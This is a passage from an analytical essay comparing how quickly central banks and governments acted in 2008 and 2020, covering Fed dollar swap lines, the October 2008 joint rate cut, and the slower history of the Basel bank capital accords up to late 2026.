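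Congress unintentionally made it easier for the Fed to lend dollars abroad when the bank rescue law of 3 October 2008 allowed it to pay interest on commercial banks' deposits. Dollars that the Fed lends abroad end up as these deposits, and too many of them push the overnight rate towards zero. Until October the Fed absorbed the surplus by selling government bonds and then by having the Treasury borrow extra money and leave it at the Fed, but the legal ceiling on government debt limited the second method. Paying interest on the deposits gave banks less reason to lend the money out for almost nothing. According to the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008), Dudley told the committee that this power was very important because the Fed could now expand its lending without losing control of its interest rate. The Fed's legal independence let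 it choose whom to lend to, but it could lend on this scale more easily with a power that only legislators could give.

Borrowing under the lines rose from $62 billion in mid-September to nearly $500 billion six weeks later and peaked at more than $580 billion in December. The borrowers repaid everything with interest, and the Fed closed the lines on 1 February 2010.

The Fed moved quickly after Lehman partly because of the delay of the previous year. By then it had a working contract with the ECB and the Swiss, and King had already discussed a British line informally with Kohn. But Japan and Canada received new lines as quickly as the ECB received a bigger one, so having a contract to copy and a frightened committee seems to have helped nearly as much as having a signed agreement.

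### The joint rate cut of 8 October

To cut interest rates together, the governors had to agree about inflation as well as about banks, and for most of September they disagreed. The ECB had raised its rate in July, and the FOMC kept its own at 2% the day after Lehman failed. In mid-September Trichet still described the euro area's slowdown as a temporary trough, but then banks such as Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch group, needed rescuing. On 2 October he said that the ECB had begun to consider a cut, and hinted that it might not wait for its next meeting on 6 November.

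Lanman (2008), a Bloomberg reporter, reconstructed what followed. On Saturday 4 October Bernanke began telephoning Trichet and King, and the three talked repeatedly through Monday. At 6 a.m. New York time on Tuesday they held a conference call with Shirakawa and Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of Canada. The five agreed changes to a joint statement that the Fed had drafted. At 5.30 that afternoon the members of the FOMC met by videoconference from across the United States.

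The Star Tribune's *Bernanke's statements on Oct. 7, 2008 are really pretty remarkable* (2014) includes part of the transcript. Bernanke argued that inflation was no longer much of a threat and that the panic would damage growth. But he admitted that he might not have proposed a cut that day without the chance to act with five other central banks. He said a joint cut would improve confidence more than the Fed acting alone, and he would worry less about a fall in the dollar. He considered the ECB the key to the plan, since a joint move gave it a way "to get out of the corner" it had painted itself into. Robert Rasche, who represented the St. Louis Fed, was unconvinced but had no vote, and the ten who voted approved the cut unanimously.

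At 7 a.m. in Washington on Wednesday 8 October 2008, the Fed, the ECB, the Bank of England, the Bank of Canada and Sweden's Riksbank each announced an interest rate cut of half a percentage point. The new rates were 1.5% in the United States, 3.75% in the euro area, 4.5% in Britain, 2.5% in Canada and 4.25% in Sweden. The Swiss National Bank also cut. The Bank of Japan, whose rate was already only 0.5%, declared its support but did not cut, and China separately cut by 0.27 percentage points.

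The governors announced the cut four days after their first call about it and 23 days after Lehman failed. They had talked to each other throughout September, so a lack of contact cannot explain the 19 days before that call. The cut had to wait for the ECB to change its view of the economy. After that, legal independence saved time because each governor needed only the consent of his own committee. The participants could also prepare in private. American law requires the Fed's board to give notice of its meetings, but a conversation among fewer than four board members does not count as a meeting. Bernanke therefore often worked through ideas with two other board members, Kohn and Kevin Warsh, and with Timothy Geithner, the president of the New York Fed, who was not on the board.

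Share prices kept falling after the cut. Henn (2008), in *Coordinated rate cuts unprecedented*, reported that the Dow Jones index had lost 200 points before lunch, and The Washington Times (2008) described the main American indexes as losing ground again amid more bad economic news. *Bankers' Trust* judges the effect on markets to have been modest at best. One day's share prices are weak evidence, since nobody knows how far they would have fallen without the cut. But Bernanke had not expected much from it. He told the committee that only government money could solve the problem, not lower interest rates, and he called the cut a bridge until that money arrived.

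### Fourteen partners and at least seven refusals

The Fed eventually opened lines to fourteen central banks. New Zealand and four emerging economies (Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea) were the last to join, on 28 and 29 October. *Bankers' Trust* lists seven countries that asked for a line and were turned away: Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey. The true number may be higher, because the Fed removed the names of several applicants from the published transcript.

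Guillermo Ortiz, the governor of the Bank of Mexico, had approached Fed officials at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank earlier in October. Several large Mexican companies had bet that the dollar would not rise, and their losses threatened to start a flight from the peso. Mexico already had a $3 billion line with the Fed under a regional agreement, but Ortiz wanted a larger one, mainly to reassure investors.

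The committee hesitated much more over this group than over the rich countries. Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed feared that other central banks would jointly demand the same treatment, and preferred to send even large countries to the IMF. Fed staff replied that the IMF had only about $250 billion to lend, and that four Fed lines of $30 billion each would leave more of that money for other countries. They proposed three tests. A country had to be large or financially important, it had to have followed sound policies and have problems that came mainly from abroad, and a line had to be likely to help. Kohn later said he had found it uncomfortable to judge the soundness of other countries' policies.

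Bernanke also consulted Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, who agreed that these were the right four. Although the Fed is very independent and did not legally need their approval, it made sure they would not object to the decision most likely to offend foreign governments.

Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea received less generous terms than the rich countries. Each could borrow up to $30 billion until 30 April 2009, but needed approval for each drawing. The subcommittee could approve no more than $5 billion at a time, so a country that wanted the full amount on the subcommittee's authority had to ask six times. The Fed also retained a right to approve individual drawings by the rich countries, even those without a limit, so the approval rules differed only in degree. For the four, the Fed could also seize any assets that a defaulting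 central bank kept at the New York Fed. South Korea borrowed just over $16 billion at its peak, and Mexico borrowed $3.2 billion once. Brazil and Singapore never used their lines.

### Personal trust or American banks?

In *Bankers' Trust*, the political scientist Aditi Sahasrabuddhe argues that the Fed lent to governors it trusted. Her interviewees include Bernanke, King, Trichet, Shirakawa and Duvvuri Subbarao, who became governor of the Reserve Bank of India in September 2008. Trichet told her that the governors had worked as a "collective brain". She describes central bank leaders agreeing swaps by telephone before seeking approval at home.

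Sahasrabuddhe's main rivals explain the Fed's choice of recipients by economic interest. One explanation is that the Fed lent where American banks had the most money at stake, because a foreign collapse would have hurt them. Sahasrabuddhe accepts that this exposure is a key predictor of who received a line. Another is that the Fed lent where banks were shortest of dollars. Allen and Moessner estimated these shortages from BIS banking statistics and found a statistically significant link between a country's shortage and its chance of receiving a dollar line. But four of the countries that the Fed refused (Chile, Iceland, India and Turkey) were among the fifteen with the largest shortages.

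Mexico, India and Iceland are the cases on which the book spends most time, and New Zealand is a useful addition.

| Country | If the exposure of US banks decided | If personal trust decided | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Line | Line | Line, with limits |
| India | Line | Refusal | Refusal |
| Iceland | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| New Zealand | Refusal | Line, if membership of the rich countries' club counts | Line |

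Mexico's case does little to separate the two explanations, because American financial interests and personal ties both fit. Citigroup owned Banamex, one of the country's largest banks, so American interests were at risk. Ortiz was also a friend of several Fed officials. When Sahasrabuddhe asked why some of them wanted to spare Mexico the stigma of the IMF, a former official replied that this is what you get when you go to dinner parties. Plosser had pointed out that most of Mexico's other big banks had European owners and could get dollars through the ECB, which weakens the argument that Mexico needed them from the Fed. But when Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed praised Ortiz in the meeting as a "very good central banker", he was judging Ortiz's competence, which a lender who had never met him might have judged the same way from his record.

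The Fed's refusal to lend to Iceland also fits both explanations. The country's economy was tiny, and the Fed did not think it important enough to the financial system. Iceland's central bank governor, Davíð Oddsson, was a former prime minister whom the Nordic governors, King and Geithner had come to distrust. They had reasons beyond personal dislike, since Icelandic banks had been quietly funding themselves at the ECB. Stefan Ingves, the governor of the Riksbank, also complained that Iceland had agreed to reforms in exchange for a Nordic credit line and delivered none of them. Any careful lender would probably have refused a borrower with that record, whether or not he liked the governor.

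India offers the strongest evidence that personal trust influenced who received dollar lines. American banks had far more at stake there than in several countries that received lines, and India's economy, at over $1 trillion, was large enough to meet the Fed's size criterion. Sheets told the committee that India would be next if it extended lines beyond the four countries. Subbarao had come from the finance ministry and told Sahasrabuddhe that he had never been a career central banker. He knew Shirakawa much better than Bernanke, and the Bank of Japan did lend India dollars. But the reason Sheets gave the committee was that India was less integrated into global finance than the four. Subbarao had also been in office for less than two months, and Japan had close economic ties with India. It is also unclear whether the committee had a formal request from India. Sheets and colleagues say that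 the transcript mentions India as a potential applicant, but *Bankers' Trust* counts it among the countries refused.

The Fed's dollar line to New Zealand is evidence against the idea that it lent where American banks were exposed, because they had very little at stake there. Friendship could explain the line, but long habit could explain it just as easily, since the Fed had decades of experience in lending to advanced economies.

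Hindsight is a problem for the interviews because many of the people Sahasrabuddhe spoke to were proud of the rescue they had taken part in. She also spoke to people on the losing side, including Subbarao and officials from Iceland and Indonesia, and the transcripts confirm some of what she heard. Sheets's version is not neutral either, since he was Ortiz's friend at the Fed and co-wrote the account that stresses economic criteria.

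Some of the book's own evidence suggests that beliefs mattered more than friendship. Several interviewees thought the Fed would have responded less actively under Sheila Bair, who headed the agency that insures American bank deposits, because she worried more than Bernanke about rewarding reckless banks. Nobody suggested that foreign governors would have trusted her less. Similarly, King stayed out in 2007 despite his old friendship with Bernanke.

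Trust probably did save time once people agreed on what to do. On 8 May 2010, as a debt crisis spread from Greece, Trichet telephoned Bernanke and made what Bernanke called a personal appeal to reopen the lines. King and Shirakawa called the next morning, and Bernanke put the request to his committee that day, a Sunday. Shirakawa recalled that Japan did not urgently need dollars, so a shortage cannot explain his call, and he thought his friendship with Bernanke had made it easier to ask. But the committee could also copy the old lines, which had expired only three months earlier. This time the Fed acted within days, and in 2013 it made five of the lines permanent.

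### The leaders' weekend in Paris

G20 leaders first met on 14 and 15 November 2008, two months after Lehman collapsed, but European leaders had agreed on something more important a month earlier. People who think leaders are slow often compare the central banks' response in September with the G20 meeting rather than with this earlier agreement.

Europe's heads of government did not act jointly at first. On Saturday 4 October 2008, the day of Bernanke's first calls, the leaders of France, Germany, Britain and Italy met in Paris and promised to support their banks, but each in its own way. Germany had already rejected a common European rescue fund. Three days later Bernanke complained to the Federal Open Market Committee about a "remarkable lack of coordination in the European Union".

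On Sunday 12 October the leaders of the fifteen euro-area countries met again in Paris. They agreed that governments would guarantee new bank debt for up to five years and put capital into banks that needed it. Britain had announced a similar plan on 8 October, and Gordon Brown, its prime minister, came to explain it to them. G7 finance ministers and central bankers had adopted common principles in Washington on Friday 10 October, so some of the leaders' work was already done. Germany and France announced the sums on Monday 13 October, and the German parliament passed the necessary law on 17 October.

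The leaders agreed 27 days after Lehman's collapse, four days after the joint rate cut and one day after the FOMC voted to remove the limits on its largest swap lines. They needed eight days from their unsuccessful first meeting, while the governors needed four for the rate cut. This contradicts the strong form of the claim. Central banks were clearly faster on the swap lines, adding seven new partners within nine days of Lehman's collapse, but in October they were only days ahead, even though the leaders had to get more governments to agree and some needed parliamentary approval.

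The governments could move so quickly partly because each promised to support its own banks with its own money, so no country had to pay for another's losses. Their plan, like the rate cut, was a set of national decisions announced together. They also had reason to hurry because Ireland had guaranteed its banks on 30 September, and savers elsewhere could move their money to whichever country offered the safest deposits.

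The guarantees may also have done more good than the rate cut. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, market pressures eased somewhat after the American government announced capital and guarantees for its banks on 14 October and other countries announced similar programmes. The limits on the swap lines were removed at the same time, so nobody can separate the effects of that change from those of the guarantees and capital.

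The leaders look slower if their response is timed from the first warning. According to Central Banking's *King called for global bailout in March 2008*, a report on a leaked American diplomatic cable, King told the US ambassador and a senior Treasury official that spring that the banks' problem was now solvency rather than a shortage of cash. He suggested that four advanced economies provide the capital together. Only governments could commit taxpayers' money to that, and they did so seven months later, but separately.

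## March 2020: agreements already in place

### What the central banks settled in 2013

In November 2009, three months before the Fed closed its crisis lines, Nathan Sheets proposed standing lines with the central banks of the euro area, Britain, Japan, Switzerland, Canada and Mexico, according to *Bankers' Trust*. He thought the Fed could easily enlarge an existing programme in the next crisis, but that its officials would struggle to negotiate a new one after the people who had built the first had left. The Fed let the lines lapse anyway. It reopened them in May 2010 but renewed them only for limited periods. In December 2012 it extended them by another year, to 1 February 2014 (Federal Reserve 2012).

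On 31 October 2013 the Fed and five other central banks, not including Mexico's, made their temporary swap lines available until further notice (Federal Reserve 2013). The new arrangements linked each of the six banks to every other, forming fifteen pairs. Each bank could obtain any of the other five currencies if it and the bank issuing that currency both judged that market conditions warranted it. According to the Fed's minutes, a couple of FOMC participants had reservations about swap lines in general or about how the committee would govern standing ones, but the vote was unanimous.

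These lines are less permanent than they sound. Wall Street On Parade's *Fed Minutes Reveal a Dangerous Power Grab by New York Fed*, a hostile blog post, quotes minutes in which the committee kept an annual review of who took part. *Bankers' Trust* notes that in the 1990s, under Alan Greenspan, the Fed dissolved the standing lines that Coombs had created.

To lend dollars through a foreign central bank, the Fed needs a contract, accounts to move the two currencies, and people at both ends who know the procedure. By March 2020 all of this was in place and used regularly. The ECB and the central banks of Britain, Japan and Switzerland each offered one-week dollar loans every week. Canada's central bank also had an agreement but held no regular auctions. The agreements left open the price, the length of the loans and the frequency of the auctions, and the central banks changed all three within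 a week that March.

### From 15 to 31 March

Monday 9 March is a reasonable date for the trigger. The pandemic was already frightening investors when Saudi Arabia and Russia started an oil price war, and markets for company debt deteriorated quickly that week. The details come from the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on March 15, 2020*, a transcript released after the customary five-year delay, as reported in Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026). Lorie Logan, who managed the Fed's market operations, told the committee that the premium for dollars in the commercial swap market had risen sharply in recent days. Hedge funds, asset managers and managers of official reserves were selling US government bonds (Treasury securities), and some dealers had stopped trading all but the newest.

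| Step | Announced | Days after 9 March | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower price and 84-day loans on the standing lines | 15 March | 6 | Week of 16 March |
| Temporary lines for nine more central banks | 19 March | 10 | Differed by country |
| One-week loans offered daily instead of weekly | 20 March | 11 | 23 March |
| Repurchase facility for other central banks | 31 March | 22 | 6 April |

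Nobody has published the date of first contact. But the Fed's staff circulated the text of the joint statement on Saturday 14 March, so the six central banks had probably agreed on most of it by then. The Federal Reserve's *Coordinated Central Bank Action to Enhance the Provision of U.S. Dollar Liquidity* (2020) gives the new price as 0.25 percentage points above the overnight index swap (OIS) rate, which is roughly the average overnight interest rate that traders expect over the life of the loan. The old price was 0.5 points above it. On a loan of $1 billion for 84 days, the cut saves the borrower

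$1,000,000,000 × 0.0025 × 84/360 ≈ $583,000.

The longer loans probably mattered more, because a bank that has lent dollars for three months gets limited comfort from a loan it must renew every week.

Fed Chairman Jerome Powell approved these changes himself, under authority the committee had delegated to him. The members spent far more of that Sunday's meeting on cutting the Fed's own interest rate by a full percentage point, which Loretta Mester of the Cleveland Fed voted against. Powell told them that the rate cut could have waited until Wednesday, but that waiting three more days to deal with the markets would have been unwise. Unlike in 2008, the central banks did not cut rates together. The ECB and the Bank of Japan already had rates below zero.

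On 19 March the Federal Reserve (2020) opened temporary swap lines totalling $450 billion: $60 billion each for Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea and Sweden, and $30 billion each for Denmark, New Zealand and Norway. The next day, the six central banks with standing lines agreed to replace the weekly auctions of one-week dollar loans with daily ones until at least the end of April (Federal Reserve, *Coordinated central bank action to further enhance the provision of U.S. dollar*, 2020).

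The last step helped central banks that had no swap line. Under the repurchase facility that the Federal Reserve (2020) announced on 31 March, a foreign central bank with an account at the New York Fed could exchange Treasury securities for dollars and reverse the exchange later. According to the Federal Reserve's *FIMA Repo Facility FAQs* (2020), one purpose was to reduce these central banks' need to sell their securities, because such sales were adding to the trouble in the American market. The Fed held American government debt as security, so it did not have to trust a foreign governor or even know him. The facility did little for central banks that owned few Treasury securities.

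On the day of the announcement, the economist Daniela Gabor complained that the facility created two classes of central bank. Notes on the Crises' *The Federal Reserve's Coronavirus Crisis Actions, Explained (Part 4)* quotes her view that the Fed treats its swap partners as peers and other central banks like private commercial banks.

### Did the loans make dollars cheaper?

Lending under the swap lines peaked at about $449 billion in late May 2020, compared with more than $580 billion in December 2008. The Bank of Japan was the largest borrower.

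The loans should also have helped banks that never took one. Suppose a euro-area bank would have to pay 1.5 percentage points above the OIS rate for dollars in the commercial swap market, while the ECB offers them at 0.25 points above it. Borrowing $1 billion from the ECB for 84 days would save the bank about $2.9 million (1.25% of $1 billion, times 84/360). Dollar lenders in the market then lose customers until they lower their own price, so the central bank's price acts as a ceiling. Market prices can still rise above it because a bank needs acceptable collateral and has to wait for the next auction, though daily auctions shortened that wait.

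Schenk (2020), in *Central bank cooperation and US dollar liquidity*, credits the economist Ricardo Reis, among others, with assessing how well recent swaps worked. Reis and Saleem Bahaj tested the ceiling using an earlier price cut, in November 2011, when the Fed and its partners lowered the charge from 1 percentage point above the OIS rate to 0.5. They compared currencies whose central banks had a swap line with those whose central banks had none, before and after the cut, and the evidence supported the ceiling. The comparison is useful because a general improvement in markets would have helped both groups.

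The effect of the swap lines in March 2020 is harder to judge, because other measures arrived at the same time. On the day the six central banks cut the price of dollars, the Fed also promised to buy at least $500 billion of Treasury securities and $200 billion of mortgage securities, and it soon added several domestic lending programmes. The Federal Reserve minutes of April 2020 record that the severe strains in short-term funding markets had subsided, and list the swap lines among the measures that were "likely important" in this. That is an official's judgement about the whole package, not an estimate of what the lines achieved. The six central banks evidently did not think their first step was enough, since they took another five days later.

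### What the standing agreements added

In 2007 the ECB got its first crisis line 119 days after the BNP Paribas announcement. In 2020 the central banks improved their existing lines six days after the trigger. The agreements of 2013 do not explain the whole difference, because the nine countries that got temporary lines waited only four days longer than the standing partners, even though their earlier crisis lines had expired in February 2010. In 2008 the same nine had received their lines between 9 and 44 days after Lehman failed.

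The agreements made more difference to how soon dollars reached borrowers. Banks in the euro area could bid for 84-day loans within days of the 15 March announcement, while the Bank of Korea held its first auction on 31 March, twelve days after the Fed announced its line. Even before 15 March, a bank in the euro area, Britain, Japan or Switzerland that urgently needed dollars could borrow them for a week at the old price without waiting for an official decision.

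The Fed's commercial paper programme gives a second comparison. The Fed had bought commercial paper, the short-term debt that companies sell to investors, in 2008, and by 15 March 2020 its officials wanted to do so again. Powell told the committee that an attempt to have the programme ready that day had failed. Lower-quality paper had become a much larger part of the market since 2008, so the Fed first had to decide which companies to help. It announced the programme on 17 March and bought its first paper on 14 April. The programme needed the Treasury secretary's approval but no foreign central bank's consent. Fed officials had as much experience with commercial paper as with swaps, but they had kept only the swap lines running.

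Experience still saved time in 2020 because nobody had to explain what a swap line was for. Schenk notes that central bankers "quickly reactivated and extended" the tools of 2007 and 2008. In December 2007, by her account, William Poole of the St. Louis Fed had objected that people would take new swaps as a sign that the Fed was about to manage the dollar's exchange rate.

The nature of the shock seems to have mattered at least as much as experience. Richard Clarida, the Fed's vice chairman, said on 15 March that policymakers can rarely identify in real time an outside shock that could cause a recession by itself. The disagreements that had delayed the first lines in 2007 mattered little now, because banks had not caused the pandemic and no central bank could treat it as somebody else's problem. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FOMC Members* (2020), several participants in the March meetings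 distinguished the shock, which they described as temporary, from the 2008 crisis.

The attacks of September 2001 help separate the effect of existing agreements from the effect of a shared sense of emergency. The emergency was obvious, and the Fed and the Bank of England arranged a new swap in about two days. The first swap line of 2007 took four months, even though central bankers had the 2001 contract to copy. These are only two cases, but they suggest that central bankers can act quickly without a standing agreement when they all see the same emergency, and that a precedent alone does not make them quick when they don't.

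The Fed also had a clear domestic reason to lend. In a statement published by MNI, a financial news service, Powell told reporters that strains in dollar markets abroad can disrupt financial conditions in the United States.

### New governors, the same list

Bernanke, Trichet, King and Shirakawa had all left office by 2020. Powell was a lawyer who had worked in private equity, and *Bankers' Trust* describes him as something of an outsider among central bankers. Christine Lagarde had led the ECB since November 2019. Andrew Bailey became governor of the Bank of England on 16 March, the day after the joint announcement.

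*Bankers' Trust* argues that Powell's personal ties mattered less because the standing lines already existed. That holds for the five permanent partners but not for the other nine, which had no such lines. The Fed chose the same nine countries it had added in 2008 and again left out India. If friendships had decided the 2008 list, new people would probably have drawn up a somewhat different one. Perhaps the Fed chose mainly on economic grounds both times, or perhaps friendship helped decide the first list and Powell's Fed copied it because that was quick and easy to defend.

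### The leaders' video calls

G7 leaders held a video call on 16 March, one day after the central banks' announcement and a week after the trigger. They promised to do whatever was necessary, to coordinate research and border measures, and to have their finance ministers talk every week. The weekly talks could start at once, but the statement did not create any facility from which anyone could borrow.

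The G20 leaders met by video on 26 March and announced that their countries were putting more than $5 trillion into the world economy. This was the total of national programmes, many of them already adopted. The leaders also asked their finance ministers and central bank governors for a joint plan. On 15 April the ministers and governors agreed to let the poorest countries suspend payments on their debts to G20 governments from 1 May. The decision came 37 days after 9 March, and the suspension began 53 days after that date. Each debtor still had to apply and settle the terms with its creditors.

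The leaders met much sooner than in 2008, when the G20 summit came two months after Lehman failed, and they met by video, so they didn't have to travel. But they had nothing like the swap lines, which could be enlarged by changing a price. The debt suspension also required creditors to wait for money from countries that might never be able to pay, while the Fed expected central banks to repay its loans within three months. Governments moved faster and with far larger sums at home, where they needed no foreign consent. Donald Trump signed a $2.2 trillion US relief law on 27 March.

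Counting from 9 March may make the leaders look faster than they were, because they had to deal with the disease as well as its effect on markets. The World Health Organization had declared an international health emergency on 30 January, 46 days before the G7 call. The central bankers' emergency, the shortage of dollars, began only in March.

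## Bank capital rules, which take the same officials years

The Fed reopened its dollar swap lines within days of Jean-Claude Trichet's request in May 2010. At the time, Trichet also chaired the group of governors and supervisors negotiating how much capital commercial banks must have. That group settled the main figures in September 2010, two years after Lehman Brothers failed, and finished the rules in December 2017. In early December 2026, the United States still had not adopted the last part.

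The people and the meetings in Basel were much the same for both tasks, so comparing the tasks can help show what else makes a network fast or slow. Zaring (2009) used a similar method in *What Makes Networks Effective*, comparing several networks that one American agency belonged to. He thought scholars had not yet explained why some networks succeed and others fail.

### Herstatt and the Basel Committee

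On 26 June 1974 West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trades. It was 4.30 p.m. in Germany and 10.30 a.m. in New York. Several banks had already paid marks to Herstatt in Frankfurt that day, but they did not receive the dollars it owed them in New York. Banks then became afraid to pay first, which disrupted currency trading.

In September the Group of Ten governors announced that they could supply cash to banks in trouble and would do so if necessary, but they declined to set rules in advance. At the end of the year, about six months after Herstatt failed, they created what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which first met in February 1975. Goodhart, who wrote a history of the committee's early years, finds that the governors were mainly worried about Herstatt, the turmoil in currency markets and whether international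 capital flows could last.

The Committee agreed its first text, the Concordat, that September, dividing supervision of banks' foreign branches and subsidiaries between the home and host countries. Seven months is quick for an international rule, but the Concordat did not specify who would pay if a foreign subsidiary failed. In 1982 the Luxembourg subsidiary of the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano defaulted, and the Bank of Italy refused to cover its debts. The Committee issued a revised Concordat in May 1983.

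### How the United States and Britain forced the pace

A bank's capital is the part of its funding, mainly money from shareholders, that absorbs losses. A bank that lends $100, using $92 from depositors and $8 of capital, can lose $8 before its depositors are at risk. Bankers usually want less capital than supervisors do, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors.

By the early 1980s the nine largest American banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, according to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. When those countries could not pay, the US government wanted to put $8.4 billion into the IMF, which would lend to the debtors. Congress agreed but demanded higher capital requirements for American banks. The banks objected that foreign competitors, especially Japanese ones, had easier rules, so Congress linked the higher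 requirements to an international agreement.

The Basel Committee was also worried about falling capital. BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* describes a broad consensus among the Committee's members on weighting each asset by its risk. Yet they had no common rule at the end of 1986. On 8 January 1987, the American regulators and the Bank of England published a joint proposal. Other countries' banks now had reason to fear that they would have to meet an Anglo-American standard to do business in New York and London. Japan reached an agreement with the United States and Britain later that year.

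The Committee published a draft in December 1987, eleven months after the bilateral deal, and the Group of Ten governors approved the accord in July 1988. (Oatley writes that the countries' leaders signed it in late 1987, but that is when the Committee published the draft.) Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply.

### What the 1988 rule cost

The accord required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their assets, with each asset's value multiplied by a risk weight. Most members of the OECD, the organisation named in the table, were rich countries.

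| Asset worth $100 | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a company | 100% | $8.00 |
| Home mortgage | 50% | $4.00 |
| Loan to a bank in an OECD country | 20% | $1.60 |
| Bond of an OECD government | 0% | $0 |

Suppose that depositors want 5% a year and shareholders 15%, and that a bank funds each $100 of company loans with $4 of capital and $96 of deposits. It pays $0.60 a year for the capital and $4.80 for the deposits, or $5.40 in total. If the rule requires $8 of capital, the bank pays $1.20 and $4.60, or $5.80. The rule therefore costs it $0.40 a year per $100 of loans, and a competitor that already had $8 of capital can now match its price. A bank that cannot raise the extra $4 has to halve its company lending.

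American bankers hoped the rules would affect their Japanese rivals this way. American banks would also have to raise more capital, but Congress was going to demand that anyway. Rich countries' governments also gained, because banks could hold their bonds without setting aside any capital, while a loan to a sound company still required $8 of capital for every $100 lent.

Japanese banks owned large blocks of shares in their customers. They had bought many of these shares long before and still recorded them at the purchase price, although the Tokyo stock market had since risen enormously. Japan wanted the unrecorded gains to count as capital, which would let its banks meet the rule without selling new shares or cutting their lending. The compromise let banks count 45% of the gains, but only toward the half of the requirement that did not have to be met with core capital such as shareholders'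 equity.

A bank that had bought shares for $2 and saw them rise to $10 had a gain of $8 and could count $3.60 of it as capital, almost half of what it needed for $100 of company loans. If the shares then fell to $5, the gain would shrink to $3 and the bank could count only $1.35. A bank that had just met the requirement would be $2.25 short and would have to find new capital or cut its lending by about $28 ($2.25 divided by 0.08). The Tokyo market lost almost half its value in the first nine months of 1990, so the concession helped Japanese banks only while share prices stayed high.

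### Two revisions

The four risk weights were crude. Oatley points out that a loan to a company with the highest credit rating required as much capital as a loan to an indebted start-up. Because the start-up paid more interest, the rule gave banks an incentive to make the riskier loan. Banks also packaged their better loans into securities that required less capital. He cites a Federal Reserve estimate that such securities amounted to more than a quarter of the total assets of the ten largest American banks.

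The Committee proposed a replacement, Basel II, in June 1999 and published the final version in June 2004. In between, German officials delayed a draft to protect advantages their banks had under the old accord. European governments resisted letting banks rate the risk of their own loans because American banks were more used to doing so. Banks eventually won the right to use their own models. Lall (2009) blames industry influence for the failure of Basel II and calls the accord an underlying cause of the financial crisis. The second claim seems too strong for the United States, whose large commercial banks were still under the 1988 rules when the crisis began.

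The financial crisis made agreement easier. In September 2009 the G20 leaders set the end of 2010 as the deadline for stronger capital rules, and the governors and supervisors agreed on higher minimums within a year. In this case, the heads of government pushed the technocratic network to go faster. The leaders endorsed the result, Basel III, in Seoul in November 2010.

The remaining part took until December 2017, mainly because regulators disagreed about how far a bank's own models could reduce its capital requirement. The Committee settled on a floor of 72.5% of the standard formula, so a bank that would need $8 of capital by the formula must have at least $5.80. European regulators resisted a high floor because many of their banks held large amounts of low-risk mortgages and relied heavily on their own models. This was a change from the argument over Basel II.

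| Agreement | Start of the count | Joint decision | Interval | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordat | Herstatt fails, June 1974 | September 1975 | 15 months | No fixed date |
| 1988 accord | Mexico cannot pay its debts, August 1982 | July 1988 | Almost 6 years | End of 1992 |
| Basel II | First proposal, June 1999 | June 2004 | 5 years | Varied by country |
| Basel III, main part | Lehman fails, September 2008 | September 2010 | 2 years | Phased in, 2013 to 2019 |
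| Basel III, last part | Lehman fails, September 2008 | December 2017 | Over 9 years | Incomplete in December 2026 |

The starting dates are debatable. The 1988 accord took only eighteen months if counted from the Anglo-American proposal. Even that is several times as long as the 119 days the ECB waited for its first swap line in 2007.

### Basel III at the end of 2026

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, proposed an American version in 2023 that would have raised capital requirements by as much as 20% for some banks. *US regulators soften bank capital rules, freeing billions for lending and buybacks* (Schroeder, 2026) describes the banks' unprecedented campaign against it, which won over many lawmakers and divided the regulators. Donald Trump appointed Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, who led the work on a new plan. The Fed's board voted 6–1 on 19 March 2026 to ask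 for public comment on it, with Barr dissenting, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026).

The new plan, together with a revised surcharge for the largest banks and other changes, would lower those banks' capital requirements by 4.8%. If a loan needs $8 of capital, a 20% increase adds $1.60 and a 4.8% cut saves about $0.38. Schroeder puts the saving for the eight most interconnected American banks at roughly $50 billion, while Barr estimated $60 billion.

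The rules were still pending on 17 November, when the Fed asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit about them as premature. The suit accuses Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to manipulate the proposal, according to Perera (2026) in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*. On 1 December Bowman told a House committee that she expected to finish the rules soon. She acknowledged that they were long overdue, more than ten years after regulators agreed on the basic standards, according to Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*, a Turkish news report.

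Since 1 January 2025, the European Union has applied all of the Basel III rules except those on market risk, which set the capital banks need against trading losses. The European Commission had already postponed the market-risk rules by two years. In June 2026 the Commission adopted temporary changes for 2027 to 2029, including a multiplier to offset increases in required capital, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. The European Parliament and the member governments had up to six months to object. The Standard's *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* quotes the responsible commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, as wanting to "preserve a level playing field" while the EU watched other countries.

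Wilkes (2026) reports in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission also planned permanent changes to the market-risk rules (FRTB), again to keep European banks level with American ones. The Commission was still working on the details on 3 December, according to Wilkes (2026) in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.

In January 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, postponed the British version by a year to 1 January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. Wilkes (2026) reported in *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves* that the PRA was struggling in September 2026 to follow the Fed's changes on market-risk models. In November, Mok (2026) reported in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* that Barclays expected its risk-weighted assets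 to rise under the new rules, while Lloyds expected to benefit. Later that month the Bank of England announced separate plans to cut capital requirements for the largest lenders focused on Britain by 0.6 percentage points, or $0.60 on $100 of company loans (The Standard, *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders*).

### Do networks work only where interests agree?

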